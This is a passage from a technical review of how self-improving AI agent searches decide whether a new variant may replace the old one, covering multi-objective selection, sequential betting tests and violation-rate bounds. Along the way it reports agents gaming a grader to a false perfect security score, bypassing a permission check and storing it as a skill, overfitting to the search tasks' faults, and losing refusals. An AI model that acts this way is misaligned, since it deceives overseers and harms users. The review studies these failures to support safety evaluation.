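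#### Harmony Harness

Yu and colleagues' search keeps several incumbents, each with its own weights for working code and secure code. It doesn't add the weighted scores together. It first forms an *ideal point* from the best score seen so far on each objective, then measures how far a variant falls short of it:

shortfall = the largest of [weight × (ideal score − variant's score)] over all objectives

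The shortfall rule selects the variant whose largest weighted shortfall on any objective is smallest. Suppose three variants score 90 and 10, 10 and 90, and 45 and 45 on two objectives. No weighted sum can select the balanced variant, because with weights that add up to 1 it totals 45, while at least one of the others totals 50 or more. The shortfall rule with equal weights does select it, because it falls 45 points short of the best score of 90 on each objective, while each of the others falls 80 points short on one.

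The table compares ways of accepting new variants on 30 tasks from SecRepoBench, where each task is to fill in missing code in a real C or C++ program. The last column counts programs that both worked and blocked the attack.

| What the search accepted | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Better working code only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Fewer violations only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
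| Hard limit on safety | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Smallest shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Yu and colleagues say the hard limit did poorly because it gives no credit for improving a variant that is already safe enough. The shortfall rule leads the weighted sum by only two tasks out of 30 in the last column, which could easily be chance. Its six-task lead in security is firmer evidence. Yu and colleagues also say that the margin comes from the whole method, not from this rule alone. A version of the search that kept the shortfall rule but dropped two other parts reached 63.3% on both measures together.

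The two objectives seldom conflicted on these tasks. In a run that tested only the shortfall rule, the front contained two variants in the first two generations, and by the third a single variant was best on both objectives. Violations were also common. The starting harness failed to block 43% of the attacks, or about 13 in 30 tasks, so there were always failures to count. If the rate were 1%, 30 tasks would produce no violations 74% of the time.

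The final harness also blocked more attacks than the starting harness on tasks the search had never used. It blocked 93.3% compared with 66.7% on tasks with familiar kinds of fault, and 66.7% compared with 46.7% on tasks with unfamiliar kinds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, run on the same tasks with both objectives combined into one score, gained 20 points of security on the search tasks and none on the tasks with unfamiliar faults. Some of its agents had written the common fault types of the search tasks into their code.

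In another experiment, the language model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any child that did not reduce the amount of working code. The search reached a perfect score, with the grader marking all 30 programs as working and secure, but when Yu and colleagues inspected the runs, they found that the code was not secure. Even if all 30 successes had been genuine, the upper bound on the violation rate would still have been 9.5%.

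#### MOAE

The search in *MOAE* allows seven runs per request. It begins with one ordinary run, then makes two generations of three children, aimed at task success, orderly tool use and safety, and runs each child once. It keeps an archive of non-dominated candidates but returns one only if that candidate is at least as safe and as successful as the first run. On 180 travel-planning requests with Gemma, the average risk score fell from 0.304 to 0.208 and the task score rose from 0.748 to 0.844. Weighting the objectives equally gave almost the same risk (0.207) but a lower task score (0.792).

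Relying on a single run is less of a problem here than in most searches, because the method returns the answer from the selected run, so the user still receives a good answer if the agent got lucky. The instructions behind that run may do worse next time, and *MOAE* acknowledges that its rule doesn't guarantee better average performance. In a real file system, choosing the safest of seven runs also doesn't restore files that another run deleted, and *MOAE* advises against using the method where actions are irreversible.

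The archives held 2.5 candidates on average. This is little evidence of how different the candidates were, since noise alone would put about four of seven identical candidates on the Pareto front if each had three independent noisy scores.

On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, the ordinary Qwen3 agent fell for 9.4% of 64 attacks, and the selected runs fell for none. Zero in 64 gives an upper bound of 4.6% on the true rate. *MOAE* warns that this result covers only the attacks in the test. When the whole search was repeated three times on other travel requests, its average risk was 0.174, compared with 0.168 for a rival method that varies the weights at random and 0.184 for taking the best of seven ordinary runs. Individual searches varied by up to about 0.02, so the three methods were hard to tell apart on safety.

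#### SHE

Qu and colleagues divide an agent's safeguards into a system prompt, a set of rules, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy for using tools. The language model GPT-5.5 reads the records of unsafe runs, decides which part was responsible and proposes a small edit to it. The search runs each of 15 tasks twice without an attack and twice under each of five kinds of attack. An edited version replaces the current one only if its safety score rises and its usefulness doesn't fall.

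The search accepted five edits in 20 rounds, which alone is weak evidence of progress. If the noise in the safety and task scores is independent, an edit that changes nothing has about a one in four chance of appearing safer and no less useful. If the search rescores both the current and edited versions each round, 20 such edits would therefore produce about five acceptances.

The final tests are better evidence. On the benchmark's other tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the share of attacked tasks that the agent still completed rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. Unsafe behaviour without an attack fell from 25.7% to 19.8%, but with 185 tasks that difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 also judged these runs, so the edits may have suited its standards. On AgentHarm, a separate benchmark with a different judge, the average harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%, which makes that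 explanation less likely. An overall average can still fall while one kind of harm increases. Per-category checks, such as those in TAME, a method for agents with memory, can detect this.

The acceptance rule would stop working if violations were rare. With a violation rate of 0.1%, an incumbent would show no violations in 180 trials about 84% of the time, and no child could then replace it, however useful the child was.

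### When the search ignores safety

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check, earns a high task score and stores the trick as a reusable skill. If selection rewards only finished tasks, later versions will inherit the skill. They recommend building security checks into selection, as evolutionary searches do with other constraints.

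In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens without such checks. They used the program AFlow to evolve a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds, testing it only on ordinary programming problems. They then asked the starting version and the best evolved version to write harmful software.

| | Starting workflow | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
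| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The evolved workflow made three independent attempts at each problem, and a further step chose the final answer from them. No part of it looked dangerous. The design is sensible for ordinary programming, where the most complete solution is usually the best, but when a request is harmful, the most complete solution is also the most harmful. In one case, the final step chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to do so.

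A short calculation suggests how much this step could matter. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any real answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ = 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, which would make refusals more common than the formula predicts. But the result shows that a search can remove most of an agent's refusals without changing the model or adding any harmful instruction.

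Adding an instruction to consider safety in the final step raised refusals only to 13.1% and lowered successful attacks to 77.5%. Refusals also fell when a coding agent stored lessons from earlier tasks, from 99.4% of harmful requests to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat those memories as references, not rules, raised this to 66.9%.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and was rated highly for it. By round 60 it had begun giving refunds it shouldn't have. A safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

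Training can also reduce refusals. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three models to improve their reasoning without any safety objective. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% after 500 steps. Gradual training caused this decline, not selection among variants. Their remedy penalises changes to the internal features that produce refusals, which make up less than 2% of the total. This penalty doesn't depend on observing violations, but it requires access to the model's internals and wouldn't have prevented AFlow's result, because that search left the model unchanged.

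Ignoring safety did less damage in Yu and colleagues' experiments. When an existing search method selected for working code alone, security rose by about 3 points on the search tasks of both benchmarks. On unfamiliar tasks, it fell by about 3 points (one task) on one benchmark and 7 points (two tasks) on the other. Working code and secure code often go together, because checking for bad input helps with both. By contrast, refusing harmful requests does not raise the score on a test that contains only harmless ones.

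## Deciding whether a new variant may replace the old one

A search inherits the faults of whichever variant it keeps, so the rule for replacing the old variant matters a lot. The usual rule is to replace it whenever the new one measures better. If the two are equally good and ties are rare, that happens about half the time. With a statistical test, the search instead replaces the old variant only when the results would be very unlikely if the new one were no better.

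### A bet on every paired case

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, builds such a test as a betting game:

1. Set the betting score E to 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the new variant on the same test case.
3. If both pass or both fail, ignore the case.
4. If only the new variant passes, multiply E by 1 + λ. If only the incumbent passes, multiply E by 1 − λ.
5. Replace the incumbent as soon as E reaches 1/α. Otherwise return to step 2, and keep the incumbent if the cases run out.

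Here α is the largest allowed chance of accepting a variant that is no better, and λ is the share of the score risked on each bet. ZayxShawn uses α = 5% and λ = 0.5, so the threshold is 20, a win multiplies the score by 1.5, and a loss halves it.

If the two variants are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely. The average multiplier is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, which makes the game fair. Suppose a player stops on reaching 20 and otherwise plays until the cases run out. No stopping rule can raise the average result of a fair game above the starting score of 1, so

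20 × chance of ever reaching 20 ≤ 1

The chance is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester looks at the score. An ordinary significance test doesn't guarantee this, because every extra look makes it more likely that a "significant" result will appear by luck.

### Two experiments with prompts

ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models. A second language model edited their prompts, making one edit per round. The acceptance rule used 40 school mathematics questions, and a separate set of 120 questions measured whether each accepted edit had really helped. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement.

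| Model size (parameters) | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits with no gain | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Higher score wins | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| 3 billion | Higher score wins | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |

The 20-point lead with the larger model could be chance, since there were only five runs and the simpler rule's results varied widely. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE here. But, unlike that test, PACE could stop early, and it scored about 18% fewer questions than the simpler rule. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.

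The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models chose their words partly at random. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on the separate questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted at most one edit in three runs of each model.

A strict rule suits both experiments because nearly all the proposed edits were useless. When useful edits are more common, a strict rule rejects more of them, and Hu and Tang found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve whole runs.

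### Eight wins in a row

In a safety test, a pass is a trial without a violation. Seven straight wins bring the score to 17 and eight bring it to 26, so a new variant needs at least eight wins to replace the old one.

Suppose the incumbent commits a violation in 1% of trials and the new variant never does. The new variant wins a case only when the incumbent commits a violation, so the test takes an average of about 800 cases, or 800 trials of each variant, and costs nearly $10,000. If the new variant has a violation rate of 0.1%, it occasionally loses a case, which raises the average to about 970. DarwinX's starting agent has a 23% violation rate, so a variant with no violations could replace it after about 35 cases.

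A larger bet needs fewer trials when losses are rare. With λ = 0.9, five straight wins are enough, which takes about 500 cases on average, but a single loss cuts the score to a tenth of its value.

Testing against a fixed limit takes even fewer trials, because the incumbent doesn't need to be tested. A test of whether a variant's violation rate is below 1% can start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0.1 after each violation. On average, the score stays the same if the true rate is exactly 1% and falls if the rate is higher. Without violations, the score reaches 20 after 332 clean trials. Each violation adds about 254 to the number of clean trials needed.

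If a child is better at the task than its parent, the tester often needs to show that it is no less safe, rather than that it is safer. This *non-inferiority test* requires a tolerance, the largest increase in the violation rate that the tester would accept. If both variants have a violation rate of 1% and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the usual sample-size formula gives about 4,900 trials of each variant. A single comparison would therefore take more trials than the running example's whole budget.

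### One decision or a whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for each decision, not for the whole run. If a search tests 200 useless variants, each with up to a 5% chance of acceptance, it could accept up to ten of them on average. *SAGE* also uses a paired test and has the same limitation. It controls the error of each comparison but reuses its validation set from one step to the next.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) spreads one error allowance over all the rounds of a search. Its method judges a batch of children together and stores the parent's result on each task to reuse for every child. It ends with one of three verdicts: a named child qualifies, no child qualifies, or the budget ran out first. To qualify, a child must improve on some tasks and lose no more than a set amount on others, which could be safety cases. In six recorded searches, the version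 that needed the fewest results reached every verdict correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of them.

That guarantee covers only the stored results, one for each variant on each listed task. A child could qualify and still commit a violation if it ran the same task again. Relying on a single result matters little for a task score averaged over many questions, but a violation that occurs in 1% of runs will usually be missing from the stored results.

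### How small losses add up

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe a family of acceptance rules with two conditions:

average score ≥ incumbent's average score + margin

score in each category ≥ anchor − tolerance

The *margin* keeps the search from accepting changes that only look better because of noise. The *tolerance* allows a small loss in any one category, such as arithmetic questions or refusals of harmful requests. The *anchor* is the baseline for measuring that loss, and can be the incumbent's score, the starting variant's score, or the best score reached so far.

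The choice of anchor matters little for one decision but a great deal over a long run. In Hamm and Zhang's example, all scores are exact, the tolerance is 2 points and the margin is 0.5. One category rises from 50% to 80%, and every later change lowers it by 1.9 points while raising the average by 0.8.

| Anchor | Final score in the category | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 32.5% | 65.0% |
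| Start | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level reached | 78.1% | 45.8% |

When each new variant is compared only with the one it would replace, every replacement can lower the standard for the next. A search that tolerates one extra percentage point of violations per replacement could go from 0.1% to 10.1% in ten replacements without breaking its rule. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also allows a small loss at each update, and Hamm and Zhang point out that these losses can accumulate. The paper's guarantee limits the share of bad updates, but keeping safety measures within a target range is left to future work.

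Hamm and Zhang also tested five rules on a language model that rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of mathematics problem, with 50 decisions per run. In 13 of the 30 runs without an anchor, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting score. None of the 30 runs anchored to the start or the best level had such a drop. Neither did any of the 15 runs anchored to the incumbent, but those averaged only about four replacements, too few for small losses to build up. In simulations with 300 decisions and strong conflict between categories, 20% to 58% of runs anchored to the incumbent lost a category, compared with about 1% or fewer of runs with the fixed anchors.

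All 13 losses had disappeared by the end of the run. In one case, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while the geometry score fell from 29% to 8%. Testing only the final prompt would have missed this drop. If the agent is in use during the search, it can do permanent damage before its safety recovers.

The protection reduced the gain in accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 44 points when the higher-scoring variant won, by 37 with the start as anchor, and by 34 with the best level as anchor.

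A separate experiment tested the margin, starting from a prompt that was already good. Without a margin, average accuracy fell by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain. With a margin of one standard error, average accuracy never fell that far in ten runs, and the final gain was almost the same.

When violations are rare, the best level reached is a poor anchor because a variant can record no violations by luck, which sets the anchor at zero. Hamm and Zhang allow for luck by placing their anchors one standard error below the measured score, but the usual standard error is also zero when no violations are recorded, so the anchor stays at zero. A limit that people choose in advance, such as 1%, avoids this problem. No anchor protects a backup safeguard. If two separate checks each prevent an agent from deleting the wrong files, removing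 one does not change any score.

### Why the guarantee is too coarse

The guarantee for a fixed anchor depends on how accurately the test measures each category. Hamm and Zhang bound the error by

error = √(ln(2Km/δ) / 2n)

where K is the number of categories, m the number of variants tested, n the number of items per category and δ the chance that some error exceeds the bound. With five categories, two variants, 1,000 items and δ = 5%, this gives √(ln 400 / 2,000), or about 5.5 percentage points.

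Both the anchor and the new score can be wrong by that much, so a category could fall by the tolerance plus 11 points. A variant's violation rate could rise from 0.1% to 11% without breaking the guarantee. Each decision would also take 10,000 trials. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 120,000 items per category.

The bound is wide because, like other Hoeffding bounds, it allows for the variance of a 50% rate, which is about 25 times the variance of a 1% rate. Methods that use the observed number of violations give much tighter bounds. The table gives upper limits on the violation rate after 1,000 trials, with the same 5% error allowance divided among the ten measurements.

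| Method | No violations | 10 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Bernstein | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Exact binomial | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The exact method could enforce a 1% limit on a variant with no observed unsafe behaviour, but it could not distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that their bounds are loose and leave it to future work to base the margin on the observed variance. Half the required margin was enough in their simulations, where all of the roughly 134,000 accepted edits produced a real gain. Those simulations measured task success, and success and failure were both common.

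### Held-out tests and reuse

A *held-out test* scores a variant on cases that were not used to choose it, so the score is unbiased, meaning right on average. Once that score influences the next choice, the same cases no longer give an unbiased score.

Hamm and Zhang measured this effect in loops of 100 decisions that all used the same small set of questions. With 10 questions per category, the measured gain was too high by 6.8 points when the model that wrote the edits saw its failures on those questions, and by 4.6 points when it saw failures on other questions instead. With 40 questions per category, the gain was overstated by about one point in both cases.

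Using new test cases for every decision would solve the problem but take a lot of resources. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reuse one fixed set safely. The search receives only the identity of the accepted variant, if any, and no scores or failed cases. Any given sequence of decisions then leads to the same next variants, whatever the test cases were. The tester can therefore count every comparison the search could make and divide one error allowance among them.

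With K new variants per round, the allowance for one comparison in round t after p replacements is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C × K^(p+1)]

Here C is the number of ways to choose which p of the first t − 1 rounds had a replacement. Rejections reduce the allowance slowly, but each replacement reduces it sharply because it could have happened in many different rounds. The table shows the effect on a search that proposes one variant per round, with α = 5% and half of each allowance used for the accept-or-reject test. The last column assumes that the incumbent violates in 1% of cases and the new variant never does.

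| Stage of the search | Straight wins needed | Average cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | 800 |
| Round 100, no replacements so far | 20 | 2,000 |
| Round 100, five replacements so far | 51 | 5,100 |

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies forest land. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The counts below cover 30 runs at each test size.

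| Rule | False replacements (2,000 / 10,000 cases) | Final gain in points (2,000 / 10,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest measured gain wins | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
| Separate 5% test for each variant | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| Error allowance split evenly | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

Sun and colleagues' method avoided false replacements with almost no loss in final performance. It requires the least evidence in the early rounds, when large improvements are still available, which is probably why it did better than the even split. Late in a search, improvements tend to be smaller and the method requires much stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues leave the control of safety as a second measure to future work.

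The ban on seeing failed cases is hard to keep in safety work. A developer who learns that an agent deleted a customer's files will want to investigate, and should. That case then belongs with the development cases, and a new one has to replace it in the held-out test.

### Correcting the reported gain

Even a search that selects good variants can overestimate the improvement. Sun and colleagues address this by calculating a lower confidence bound on the gain from each accepted change and adding up the positive bounds. With 95% confidence, the final variant is better than the starting one by at least that total. The calculation uses the same reused test set and needs no further trials.

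Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, correct the report after the search has ended. Their method, SIREN, works on a fixed shortlist of variants and a separate pool of questions:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score the shortlist on one half, and give higher-scoring variants more weight.
3. Use those weights to average the variants' scores on the other half.
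4. Repeat with new splits, and average the results.
5. Randomly reweight the questions many times to see how much the answer varies, and use that spread as the error bar.

In tests of eleven language models answering mathematics and law questions, the winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was on average within 0.2 points of it.

However, the reference value used SIREN's weights, which are nearly equal. A variant that answers 40% of questions correctly gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that answers 30%, so SIREN's figure is close to the average for the whole shortlist. Part of the winner's apparent excess may therefore be a real advantage over that average.

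This makes SIREN a poor fit for the final safety figure. Variants with violation rates of 1% and 0.1% would get almost identical weights, so the result would describe the shortlist, not the deployed agent. If no trial showed a violation, reweighting the questions would change nothing and the error bar would have zero width. It is better to choose one variant, stop changing it and test it on new cases.

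### A final check for the running example

The following plan for the running example uses 3,928 of its 4,000 trials:

1. Before the search, set aside test cases for the final check. Write down the limit (a violation rate of 1%), the number of trials (628) and the number of violations allowed (two).
2. Pick ten of the 200 variants at random and give each one 330 trials on other cases.
3. Keep the variant with the fewest violations, choosing at random if several tie, and make no further changes to it.
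4. Run it 628 times on the reserved cases, and release it only if it commits at most two violations.

Step 2 picks ten variants at random and discards the other 190 without testing them. Here, this gives a safer winner than Jaśkowski and Kotłowski's version of successive halving. Picking the ten by task score would be risky, because a shortcut that causes violations may also raise that score.

After step 3, there is about a 5% chance that the chosen variant has a violation rate of 1%. The final check would reject such a variant 95% of the time, usually after about 300 trials, since testing can stop at the third violation. The check would pass a variant with a 0.1% violation rate 97% of the time. The plan releases an agent about 92% of the time, and a released agent has about a 0.3% chance of having the 1% violation rate.

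Allowing two violations keeps the check from rejecting too many safe variants. A check that allowed no violations in 299 trials would enforce the same limit with less than half as many trials, but it would reject 26% of variants with a true violation rate of 0.1%. The betting test against a fixed limit would take about 450 trials on average for such a variant, but it could take more than 800 if two violations occurred, so it is harder to fit into a fixed budget of trials.

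In practice, nobody would know that only two violation rates were possible. The result of the final check would then be an upper bound:

| Violations in 628 trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48% |
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 2 | 1.0% |

These bounds need no correction for the 200 variants in the search, because the variant was chosen before the final trials began. But even a result with no violations is consistent with a true rate as high as 48 in 10,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a violation and cost about $18,000 for this one variant.

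The team also has to decide in advance what to do if a variant fails the check. If it kept sending new 1% variants to the same check, about one in 20 would pass. Allowing two attempts while keeping the overall error at 5% means splitting that 5% between them, which raises the number of trials per attempt from 628 to about 720. The second attempt would also need new cases if anyone had examined the failures from the first.

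This calculation leaves out the largest uncertainties. If the judge catches only 56% of violations, as the language model in *Claw-Eval* did, the check needs about 1,120 trials. If the reserved cases leave out 2% of real use, a pass with two violations gives an upper bound of about 3% on the violation rate. The trials must also come from separate scenarios rather than repeated runs of a few scenarios.

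An agent in service may also build up memories, files and permissions that no test run began with. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term *transport assumption* for the belief that success rates measured from prepared starting states still limit what an agent can do in service. Their audit cannot test that assumption. Similarly, 628 runs from a fresh state cannot test whether the limit they place on the violation rate still holds in service. A developer who expects the agent to keep its memory for months would need to run some trials on copies that already have months of stored experience.
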